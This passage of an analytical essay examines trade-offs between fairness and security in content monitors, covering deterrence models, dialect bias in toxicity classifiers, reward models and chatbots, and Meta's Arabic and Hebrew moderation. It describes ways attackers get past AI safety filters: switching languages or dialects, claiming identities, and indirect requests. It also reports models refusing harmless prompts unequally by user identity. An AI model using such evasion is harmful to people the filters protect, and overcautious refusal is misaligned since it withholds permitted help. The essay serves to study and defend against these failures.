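Jung and colleagues drop the assumption that behaviour is fixed. In their model, each person belongs to a group and decides whether to commit a crime. Crime brings a reward ρ, and staying innocent brings the value ω of an outside option, such as a legal wage. Anyone found guilty receives a penalty κ, including innocent people. These amounts vary from person to person, and their distribution can differ between groups, for instance because one group has access to fewer legal jobs.

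An adjudicator sees each person's group and a noisy signal of guilt. Before anyone decides whether to offend, the adjudicator commits to a rule for turning signals into verdicts. A person then offends if

ρ − κ × (1 − miss rate) ≥ ω − κ × false positive rate.

Rearranging gives (ρ − ω) ÷ κ ≥ D, where

D = 1 − miss rate − false positive rate.

D, which Jung and colleagues call the disincentive, is how much offending raises a person's chance of punishment. The adjudicator wants as little crime as possible, and crime in each group falls as D rises, so the adjudicator should maximize D in each group separately. Convicting on a signal raises D if the signal is more common among the guilty than among the innocent, and lowers it otherwise. The best rule therefore convicts on exactly those signals that are more common among the guilty.

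Wages and rewards affect how many people respond to D, but not how to maximise it, so the same rule is best for every group. If the signal behaves the same way in every group, the error rates are equal too. A group's base rate gives some information about its members, but none of them can change it by behaving well, so a court that uses it distorts the incentive to stay innocent.

In the two-language example, the bell curves for harmless messages and attacks cross at 1.5. Flagging everything above that score gives a false positive rate and a miss rate of 6.7% each, and a disincentive of 87%. The disincentive is 47% in A and 75% in B under the 10% rule, and 55% in both under the common threshold of 2.87. But a threshold of 1.5 would flag about 6,700 harmless messages to catch 177 attacks. Jung and colleagues' adjudicator aims only to minimize crime, so a false conviction matters only because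 it weakens the disincentive, and few companies could run a monitor on that basis.

A small extension of the model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a false alarm costs λ times as much as an attack, and that attacks are rare. The required likelihood ratio is then roughly

1 + λ ÷ h,

where h is how fast the group's attack rate falls as D rises. If false alarms cost nothing, the ratio is 1 for everybody, which is Jung and colleagues' result. Now let a false alarm cost a tenth as much as an attack, and let h be 0.001 in A and 0.01 in B, because B has ten times as many would-be attackers per message. The required ratios become 101 and 11, and the thresholds 3.04 and 2.30. The monitor that used the prior had thresholds of 3.07 and 2.30. So deterrence alone can favour nearly the same unequal treatment as accuracy does, once false alarms have a realistic price.

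Jung and colleagues list three other conditions. Base rates must respond rationally to the rule, the adjudicator must observe signals at the same rate in every group, and the signal must depend on what a person did, not on their group. They think the second and third are unlikely to hold exactly. The adjudicator's commitment to the rule also matters, because once people have made their choices, the group with more offenders still has more offenders, and an adjudicator who wants accurate verdicts will be tempted to use the prior. A developer who retrains a monitor on each month's record reintroduces the prior automatically.

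Two extensions relax the conditions on the signal. In one, police decide how much of each group to search, and they want as many successful searches as possible. The adjudicator's best rule still gives equal error rates among the people the police search. But if the police search one group three times as often, its innocent members are three times as likely to be convicted, despite the equal error rates. The police also move searches between groups until crime rates are equal. If the groups' responses to D follow the same concave curve, apart from a shift, that division of searches produces more crime than any other. A company that rewards human reviewers for the number of attacks they find should probably worry about this.

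In the other extension, the signal is more informative for one group, and equal error rates are no longer optimal. If attacks score on average 3 points above harmless messages in A but only 2 points above them in B, the best thresholds for deterrence are 1.5 and 1.0. The false positive rate and the miss rate are then both 6.7% in A and 15.9% in B, so harmless writers in B get more false alarms even though the monitor catches fewer attacks there. For bell curves like these, Jung and colleagues prove that requiring equal false positive rates or equal miss rates leads to more crime than the best rule, but less than requiring the same disincentive in both groups.

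The adjudicator's goal matters just as much. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) considers a designer who wants accurate decisions instead of good behaviour. In her example, the most accurate ordinary rule is right 78.7% of the time and leads 81% of people to comply. A perverse rule that rewards people with the worst signals is right 80.1% of the time, because it leads 87% of people not to comply and people are easier to classify when most of them behave the same way. Accuracy can therefore be a bad target when people respond to the rule, even if fairness is set aside.

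Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use the same responsiveness to incentives to get around the impossibility results. If incentives can make base rates equal, flags can be right equally often in both groups while error rates are also equal. An institution may have to attach different consequences to the same decision to achieve this, and it must if compliance is systematically harder for one group. For a monitor, that could mean suspending a flagged user in B for longer than one in A, which many people would find less fair than the disparity it removes. Penn and Patty don't recommend this. They identify cases where equal consequences are enough, and they limit the model to behaviour that people can still change, such as paying tax.

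Nobody in these models can change groups. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), which looks for the rule that minimizes the error rate of the worst-served group, makes the same assumption. This assumption is reasonable for race but not for the language of a message, which the sender can change.

### Attackers who choose their group

Suppose attackers are determined to attack and can write in any language just as easily. They pick the language with the highest miss rate, so a low miss rate in other languages doesn't help the defender. The defender can tolerate a fixed number of false alarms. If the miss rate is higher in language A than in language B, the defender can raise the threshold in B and use the false alarms this saves to lower the threshold in A. Each such step lowers the highest miss rate until the two are equal, so equal miss rates minimize the defender's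 worst-case miss rate.

With about 203 false alarms allowed, the result is again the common threshold of 2.87. Attackers get through 45% of the time, compared with 53% if they switch to A under the 10% rule. This argument holds even if no one is deterred. The defender needs to know the miss rate in each language, which takes a reasonable number of known attacks in each, but not how many attacks each language contains. Equal false positive rates are not part of the argument and follow here only because the content score works equally well in A and B.

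Imitation usually costs something. Let c be the cost of switching language and V the value to the attacker of getting through instead of being caught, including any penalty avoided. An attacker in B switches to A only if

V × (miss rate in A − miss rate in B) > c,

so a gap of up to c ÷ V can survive. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) describes the general condition, that people manipulate their features only if the cost is no more than the benefit, as a typical assumption in the field. *Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security* applies it to passengers who disguise themselves as members of a less-searched group or hire one. In that model the cost varies from person to person, so attackers switch gradually as the gap grows. If V varies too, those with the most to gain from an attack are the first to switch, and they may well be the most dangerous.

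The 10% rule has a gap of 29 points between the groups' miss rates, so it deters switching only if c is at least 29% of V. If c is 10% of V, the defender can keep a gap of ten points. With the same number of false alarms, the miss rates are then about 46% in A and 36% in B, and the monitor catches about 112 attacks. That is roughly halfway between the 105 it catches with the common threshold and the 118 it catches with the 10% rule when nobody switches. Harmless writers in B would be about twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in A, instead of ten times as likely. This fits what Cavusoglu and colleagues found, that profiling becomes more useful as it becomes harder to game.

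Machine translation and automatic rewriting push c towards zero. If translating a message costs ten cents and a successful attack is worth $100, the largest gap that can persist is a tenth of a percentage point. The prior is then almost useless against an attacker who knows about it.

Switching languages can reduce what an attacker gains, on top of the price of translation. A fraud aimed at people who read only B fails if it is written in A, while an attack on an AI system that reads both languages may lose very little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models attackers who weigh the reward from each kind of attack against the chance of detection. In equilibrium, they mimic normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding kinds of attack. The defender should then equalise attackers' expected gains. Equal miss rates do that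 only if an attack is worth the same in every language. In the model, the defender also has to randomise between thresholds, which makes the weakest point harder to find.

When rewriting is easy, harmless writers can also use it to avoid being flagged, but it is an awkward remedy. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of activists who change words or post screenshots to get past automated moderation, which takes time and resources. If a monitor relies on such workarounds, innocent people have to disguise how they write, and they may be worse at it than attackers. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies two groups, one of which finds manipulation harder than the other. A classifier that judges one group perfectly can still make errors on the other, either by rejecting qualified people in the group that finds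 manipulation harder or by accepting unqualified people in the group that finds it easier.

The argument so far assumes that attackers can change their language but not their content score. If they can also make the content look harmless with no drawback to themselves, equal thresholds won't protect the monitor. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, find that the detection rate of a system that doesn't expect distorted messages falls to zero as the attacker's drawbacks from distortion shrink to zero. A system that expects distortion does better, though still not as well as it would without an attacker.

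### A language the monitor reads poorly

Security and fairness conflict when the monitor is less accurate in one language. Suppose that harmless messages still score 0 on average in both languages, but attacks average 3 in A and only 2 in B. To keep the miss rate at 45% in both, the monitor needs a threshold of 2.87 in A and 1.87 in B. The false positive rates are then about 0.2% in A and 3% in B. An attacker gains nothing by changing language, but a harmless message in B is about 15 times as likely to trigger a false alarm. This gap does not depend on the base rate of attacks in either language.

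That rule also produces about 485 false alarms. If the defender can still afford only 203, the miss rate rises in both languages.

| | Equal false positive rates | Equal miss rates, 203 false alarms | Equal miss rates, 485 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate in A | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.20% |
| False positive rate in B | 0.20% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Miss rate in A | 45% | 58% | 45% |
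| Miss rate in B | 81% | 58% | 45% |
| Chance of getting through for an attacker who can use either language | 81% | 58% | 45% |

Equal false positive rates are fairer to harmless writers in B, but the monitor then misses 81% of attacks written in B, which gives every attacker who can write in B a reason to do so. The monitor could equalise both error rates by randomly discarding some of its evidence in A. This would meet the fairness standard but benefit only attackers, because with 203 false alarms the monitor would miss 81% of attacks in both languages.

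In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) trace the conflict to this difference in how well the data separate the two kinds of case. They measure separability with Chernoff information, which approximates how quickly the best achievable error rate shrinks. For bell curves with variance 1, it equals the squared distance between the averages divided by 8, which gives 1.125 in A and 0.5 in B. When the two values differ, adjusting the best classifier to equalise miss rates makes it less accurate for at least one group. They also give conditions under which collecting more features reduces the trade-off.

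For a monitor, that means getting better at reading B. If attacks in B also averaged 3, the miss rate in both languages would fall from 58% to 45% with the same 203 false alarms, and the false positive rate in B would fall from 1.4% to 0.2%. The false positive rate for harmless writers in A would rise slightly, but everyone exposed to the attacks would be safer. A different fairness standard can't do this because it only redistributes errors.

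### Attackers who don't fit the assumptions

Some attackers will go ahead whatever the penalty. Jung and colleagues allow for some such people, and their result holds as long as others respond to the rule. If nobody responds, every rule leads to the same amount of crime, so deterrence gives no reason to prefer equal error rates. The imitation argument still applies, and determined attackers have, if anything, more reason to look for the language in which the monitor is weakest.

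Attackers may also not know the rule. A penalty can't deter someone who is unaware of it, and an attacker who doesn't know which language the monitor trusts can't choose it deliberately. In the original example, an attacker who picks a language by coin toss gets through 38% of the time under the 10% rule and 45% of the time under the common threshold, so using the prior is better against this attacker. The common threshold becomes better once about 45% of such attackers know that A is safer, assuming the rest still toss a coin. Attackers may learn this quickly if the monitor visibly blocks messages, as happened with extra searches at airports.

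If attackers can't imitate, equal miss rates lose their special value for security. Deterrence may still favour equal error rates if attackers respond to penalties, but only if false alarms do little harm and the monitor reads both languages equally well. If attackers can't leave B and don't change their behaviour in response to the monitor, the usual argument for accuracy applies. The 10% rule then catches more attacks for the same total number of false alarms, but in the original example harmless writers in B get 106 of those false alarms instead of 20.

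## Dialect and stated identity in toxicity classifiers and chatbots

The worked examples used invented error rates for an invented language B. Researchers have measured real error rates for dialects, first in classifiers that look for abuse on Twitter and later in chatbots. Most of this work concerns African American English, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes as a rule-governed variety with more than 30 million speakers.

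### Abuse classifiers trained on tweets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on a much larger set of tweets to see whether their predictions varied with dialect.

Those tweets had no dialect labels, so Davidson and colleagues used an earlier model to infer the dialect. Its developers had matched tweets sent from known places with census figures on the race of the people living there, and the model learned which words were associated with which population. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets were on average at least 80% "black-aligned" or at least 80% "white-aligned", which left 1.1 million black-aligned tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. These labels describe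 the language rather than the writer's race, since not all African Americans use the dialect and some people who use it are not African American.

One classifier marked 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Another marked 17.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of the white-aligned ones as abusive. The only significant gap in the other direction was for a "racism" label that one classifier gave to about 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of black-aligned ones.

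These figures are shares of all tweets, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which of the 15.6 million tweets were abusive. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in what people wrote. A racial term that often causes false alarms appeared in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. A common sexist insult appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, most of the gaps shrank, but the bias persisted.

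Sap, Card and colleagues investigated the source of the bias in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). In widely used datasets, markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels. Models trained on that data labelled tweets in the dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The same was true of tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, so the result does not depend entirely on inferring dialect from words. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate of up to 46% for the dialect from the 2019 study.

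Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on the annotators, the people who label the training data. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Because the tweets were the same, at least part of the link between dialect and toxicity came from the labelling, and a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would still have been biased.

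The new labels may not always be right. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that information about the author can strengthen annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. An annotator reluctant to flag posts by Black authors might also leave real abuse unflagged.

Toxicity labels also depend on who does the labelling. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). A classifier trained on such labels would flag more harmless text by Black writers and miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

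A cue can become misleading even if every label is correct. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Dixon and others of the classifier behind Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. The classifier had learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where words for identities such as "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments, so it gave high toxicity scores to comments in which people simply said they were gay. Better annotators would not have solved this, because the insults in the training data really were insults. The data had too few harmless uses of the same words.

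### Attempts to remove the bias

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses adversarial training. A second model learns to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it, while the classifier learns to detect abuse and make that prediction fail. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with little loss of accuracy. The method targets classifiers that learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse, which can happen even with perfect labels.

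Other researchers tried to repair the labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a method in which the language model GPT-3 rewrites black-aligned tweets in white-aligned English to correct their labels. This works only if the rewriting keeps the meaning and annotators judged standard English fairly. The survey also covers ensemble methods, in which one model learns the obvious shortcuts so that another has to learn something else.

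None of this solved the problem permanently. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) review the earlier work and call methods that try to detoxify a model after the fact "often brittle". Their own experiments concern a different stage, the training of chatbots.

### Reward models

A reward model scores candidate answers during a chatbot's training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model misjudges a dialect, the chatbot may learn to refuse at the wrong times.

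Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They ran each prompt and its answers in standard English and in a machine translation into African American English (which they call African American Language). The models gave the better answer the higher score less often in the dialect, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

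The errors included both unsafe answers and needless refusals. When a user asked for the code to a partner's phone, one model preferred a refusal in standard English but an answer that gave out a code in the dialect. When an owner asked where to have a sick dog put to sleep, another model preferred a flat refusal only in the dialect.

All 17 models also gave lower scores to answers in the dialect than to the same answers in standard English. Results were mixed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 human-written texts in African American English, each paired with a standard English version by a person. Six models scored the dialect lower, nine scored it higher and two showed no clear difference. Reviewers had rated one set of the translation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may partly have been penalising awkward text in the first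 test. However, the two tests are hard to compare because the human texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models are not built to score.

Artificial dialect can also make a bias look smaller than it is. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence of this and uses 17,479 real tweets instead. In its tests, all six open models were more likely to continue African American English text in standard English than in dialect. When the models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, 15% to 53% of the tweets, depending on the model, got a different label after translation into standard English. Some of those changes probably come from the translation itself, but a monitor that reads tone would face the same difficulty with dialect.

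### Stating an identity and implying one

People seldom tell a chatbot their race, but many reveal something about themselves by how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each.

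The instruction came in six versions. Three included a short self-description by a Black, White or Singaporean man who works in sales. The other three had no self-description and were in plain English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. This produced more than 24,000 answers. Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone.

Haq and Saldías count two kinds of refusal. In a hard refusal, the model states that it can't or won't answer. In a soft refusal, it avoids the task, for instance by asking the user for the full prompt. Each row below covers 2,201 prompts.

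| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Hard refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated Black user | 630 (28.6%) | 7 |
| Stated White user | 440 (20.0%) | 15 |
| Stated Singaporean user | 408 (18.5%) | 6 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 (5.3%) | 3 |
| Plain English, no stated identity | 95 (4.3%) | 5 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 (0.7%) | 2 |

They conclude that writing in dialect acts as a "dialect jailbreak", which gets users past the model's safeguards and reduces refusals to near zero. For African American English, their table doesn't support this. The refusal rate drops from 28.6% to 5.3% when the user both stops stating an identity and starts writing in dialect. Removing the stated identity while keeping plain English lowers the rate to 4.3%, and adding the dialect then raises it by one point. Removing the stated identity therefore accounts for the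 whole drop.

That one-point rise amounts to 21 answers. A simple significance test gives about a one-in-seven chance of a gap at least that large by luck, so dialect may have made no difference in that case. The rate for Singlish, however, is well below that for plain English, and luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The paper's statistical model hides this distinction because it treats plain English without a self-description as the White version of the "dialect" condition. Its main estimate of the effect of dialect therefore measures what happens when a White user stops describing himself. The "near zero" figure is also a prediction for a typical prompt, but Gemma refused some prompts far more often than others. The actual refusal rate for African American English, counting both kinds, was 5.4%.

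The comparison among the stated identities is much better controlled, because only the word for the group changes. Gemma gave the Black user soft refusals 8.6 points more often than the White user, but the White user's rate was still 15.7 points above that for plain English with no self-description. Something in the self-description, whether the race, gender or job, seems to have raised the rate. The experiment can't separate these, since no version gave the gender and job without a race. The self-descriptions also included a request for help, but that is probably not the cause, because both dialect instructions included one too.

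It is also unclear whether safety training has much to do with the unequal refusals. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard, and the user identified as White received the most of these. Asking for the rest of the sentence might also be a reasonable response to a fragment. Haq and Saldías reply that the fragments were the same in every version, so a real need for clarification should not depend on the user's race. They found 706 fragments that Gemma completed in some versions and refused in others. This is good evidence that the model served users unequally, but not that dialect would help anyone obtain harmful content. Haq and Saldías leave truly malicious requests to future research.

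The dialect in the experiment was also synthetic. The researchers drafted the instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic guidelines, but they represented each dialect with only one rewritten instruction, repeated for every prompt. The sentences from Wikipedia stayed in standard English. The low rate for Singlish may be due to the wording of its one instruction, which could have made the task clearer.

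### The same request from a different person

A user's stated identity can make a chatbot more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used court cases from China and the United States to write 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts. They then varied how the users described themselves.

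In the US tests, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, gave safe answers less often to users who said they were not White. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 to 5.4 for o3-mini. In the Chinese tests, GPT-4o gave safe answers about 4 to 7 points less often to elderly users than to young adults. Users in low-prestige occupations and users without a religion also got more unsafe answers. Neither gender nor belonging to a minority in China made a significant difference.

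The team looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The model was more likely to help with a crime when its reasoning associated the user's group with low warmth or low competence. This is a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that attackers could claim whichever identity gets the most help. Making the claim takes no effort, so even a small gap between identities is worth exploiting, by the earlier argument about imitation. On these figures, though, the gain would be modest, because GPT-4o already gave unsafe answers to about 43% of the requests when users stated no identity.

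The identity of the group a request targets can also affect whether a model refuses. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for toxic requests and filled them in with 41 groups. Across the models they tested, refusal rates were consistently high for content about Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, and low for content about Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. A model that recognised prejudice itself would treat these groups alike, so the pattern suggests that the models rely partly on which groups usually need protection and miss the same abuse when it targets others. Khorramrouz and Levy also showed that an indirect approach could exploit this unevenness to obtain content about groups that the models normally protected.

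The clearest base-rate stereotype in these tests concerns eating disorders. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online forum to three recent open models, with and without a short user profile. Answers were safer for women than for men, and for White users than for Black or Asian users, mostly by less than five points on a 100-point scale. But answers for users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher in two of the models and 25 points higher in the third. This fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women, and it gives other people at risk less protection.

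Some extra caution could be justified, however, because body mass index can be relevant to risk. The profiles gave both a current and a goal value, and someone who is already very thin and wants to lose more weight may be in more immediate danger. The scores also came from a language model that had the profiles as input, while the clinician who checked its grading looked only at answers to questions without a profile. If the grader had the same stereotyped bias, it could have distorted the gap in either direction.

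These experiments all state an identity outright, but results can change when a test conveys it differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, past conversations and direct labels as cues for the same groups. As its title suggests, the conclusions depend on the cue, so a test that changes only a name can miss a bias that another cue would reveal.

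The effect of naming a group or dialect directly also varies between studies. Haq and Saldías describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a text mentioned African Americans but negative ones when it only used their dialect. By contrast, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that telling a model that someone speaks a German dialect increased bias more than dialect writing did. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models linked words from a Dutch urban variety with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. The link was stronger when the test named the language varieties and ethnic categories, especially in larger models.

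A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models not to say negative things about Black people but have paid little attention to speakers of Bavarian or Straattaal. A label can then trigger caution if safety training covered it and a stereotype if it didn't. That caution may lead a model to avoid insulting a user, refuse a harmless task or look harder for signs of danger.

### Image filters that err in opposite directions

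Dialect can make one filter more likely to flag a text and another less likely to flag the same text. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this in *Not Safe for All* on filters that check prompts for image generators. They had a language model translate 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones from standard English into each of five other varieties of English.

They compared three filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation tool. In the table, FPR is the false positive rate.

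| Variety of English | NSFW-T: FPR | NSFW-T: miss rate | LatentGuard: FPR | LatentGuard: miss rate | OpenAI: FPR | OpenAI: miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 0.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 0.2% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 0.3% | 71.5% |
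| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |

Kim and colleagues say that LatentGuard "over-flags" harmful prompts in dialect. The term is odd, because a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. LatentGuard is still unequal, since it flags harmful prompts less often when they are written in standard English.

If NSFW-T's scores follow bell curves with variance 1, as in the two-language example, its two error rates imply that scores for African American English are about 0.56 higher than for standard English on harmless prompts and 0.61 higher on harmful ones. The filter separates harmful from harmless prompts about equally well in both varieties, but it adds a roughly constant amount for the dialect, as a prior would. The shift is about the size expected from a filter that treats the odds of harm as two and a half times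 higher in African American English, although the odds were identical in this test.

Chicano English raises NSFW-T's scores and also makes it worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Scores rise by about 0.85 for harmless prompts and only 0.14 for harmful ones, so the two groups move closer together.

OpenAI's tool misses more harmful prompts in most of the dialects, while its false positive rate stays close to zero. One likely reason is that dialect replaces some of the wording the tool uses to recognise harm, which lowers the score unless the dialect itself raises it enough to compensate. A filter trained on data in which dialect correlates with toxicity would lose the same evidence, but the dialect could raise its score by more than the lost wording lowered it. This would explain how dialect can push two filters in opposite directions, though it remains a guess for OpenAI's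 tool, whose training data is not public.

Filters might instead react to any unfamiliar text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard English prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its reaction to African American or Chicano English. Unfamiliarity explains more of the results for OpenAI's tool, where typing errors alone produced over a third of the extra misses for African American English and about 60% of those for Jamaican English.

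Indian English made little difference to NSFW-T and OpenAI's tool. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that filters penalise the features of marginalised dialects rather than unfamiliar grammar in general. For harmful prompts, a simpler explanation is that the Indian English versions hardly differed from the originals. They scored 0.97 on the same measure of similarity, where 1 means identical.

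Dialect had little effect on the image generator itself but a strong effect on PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a safety signal to the text before the generator uses it. By a rough measure of unwanted changes, PromptGuard spoiled about 20% of harmless images for prompts in standard English, 44% for African American English and 50% for Chicano English. A safeguard that works during image generation spoiled about 1% or fewer in every variety. This indicates that most of the problem comes from how the systems process text.

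The translations weaken the whole study. No native speakers wrote or checked them, although back-translation by a second model indicated that the meaning had survived. Kim and colleagues also kept only the harmful prompts that the first model translated into all five dialects without refusing, so the worst content may be missing. In another experiment, a classifier trained only on standard English showed a similar bias, which nearly vanished when 1% of the training prompts were in dialect. But the training and test prompts came from the same translator, and real speech varies a good deal more than its translations.

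The best dialect for an attacker depends on the filter. Standard English works better against NSFW-T, which misses 28.4% of harmful prompts in Standard English and 11.9% in African American English. Against OpenAI's tool, writing in dialect helps the attacker slightly, but the tool misses at least 70% of these prompts in every variety.

A developer could reduce NSFW-T's false positives on African American English by setting a separate, higher threshold for it. Under the bell-curve assumption, matching standard English's false positive rate of 15.6% would give a miss rate of about 27%, close to standard English's 28.4%. Harmless users of the two dialects would be flagged equally often, and attackers would gain almost nothing by switching to African American English. The same correction for Chicano English would raise its miss rate to about 56%, roughly twice that of standard English, and give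 attackers a reason to imitate the dialect.

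## Arabic and Hebrew moderation at Meta

In the dialect experiments, every text went through the same filter. But in May 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran an automatic classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and had none for Hebrew.

That month, protests over evictions in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, then called for an independent study of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), whose review came out in September 2022.

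### What went wrong in May 2021

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined individual removals and analysed internal data on cases in both languages. It found wrongful removals and missed violations in both. But Meta made more wrongful removals per user in Arabic, and its systems flagged Arabic posts as possible violations at a significantly higher rate. Hebrew had more missed violations, which BSR attributes largely to the lack of a classifier and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

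BSR gives no percentages, because the data weren't good enough for detailed publication. It also had no figures for how many posts in each language broke the rules. More wrongful removals per user don't necessarily mean a higher false positive rate, since Arabic speakers may have posted more about the fighting. Some of the extra detections may also reflect more violations.

The finding that Meta lacked a Hebrew classifier is firmer, because it doesn't depend on those counts. Having no classifier is equivalent to setting an infinite threshold, so the system raises no automatic false alarms in Hebrew and misses every violation that no user reports and no moderator sees.

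In its review, BSR separated intentional bias, deliberately treating some people differently, from unintentional bias, where a policy looks neutral or exists for legal reasons but affects some people differently. BSR found no intentional bias in the company as a whole or among individual employees, but found several instances of unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It identified causes in both the rules and the system that enforced them.

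The main problem among the rules was Meta's policy on dangerous organizations. US law forbids companies to give "material support" to groups the government designates as foreign terrorist organizations. Meta's policy partly reflects that law, and it also banned praise of those groups. According to BSR, legal designations around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas is designated, but it also governed Gaza, and the policy had no exception for praising a designated group's work in government. A Palestinian discussing local politics was therefore more likely to break the rule than an Israeli doing the same, and the penalties were steep.

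Palestinians probably did violate this policy more often, but partly because of how the policy defined a violation, so even a true base rate can reflect the policy as well as people's behavior. A classifier could learn that pattern from perfectly accurate labels.

The labels probably weren't accurate, though. BSR thought Meta might not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. The reviewers' decisions became training data, so the classifier probably learned their mistakes, and it also had fewer examples of Palestinian Arabic. Toxicity classifiers learned misjudgements of African American English in the same way. Hebrew is more standardized and its speakers live mostly in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers usually knew the context.

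Some errors had simpler causes. A contractor copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade added #AlAqsa to a hashtag block list. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results. Wrongful removals also left "strikes" on users' accounts, which could reduce how many people saw their later posts. The strikes stayed in place for users who didn't appeal.

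### Lower thresholds after October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent posts surged, and Meta responded by lowering the confidence its classifier needed to remove violent and graphic content automatically, according to the Oversight Board's December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital*. The Board's companion decision, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, adds that Meta did the same for hate speech, incitement and bullying. The changes covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language, and Meta had not reversed them by December 11. Meta had limited capacity for human review and accepted more wrongful removals in return for fewer missed violations.

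Meta treated the Palestinian territories differently from their neighbours when moderating comments. US Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the company lists the thresholds The Wall Street Journal reported for hiding a comment. The last column of the table is calculated from those thresholds.

| Where the rule applied | Confidence needed to hide a comment | Harmless comments hidden for each violating one, among those exactly at the threshold |
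| --- | --- | --- |
| Normally | 80% | 0.25 |
| Much of the Middle East after October 7 | 40% | 1.5 |
| The Palestinian territories, soon afterwards | 25% | 3 |

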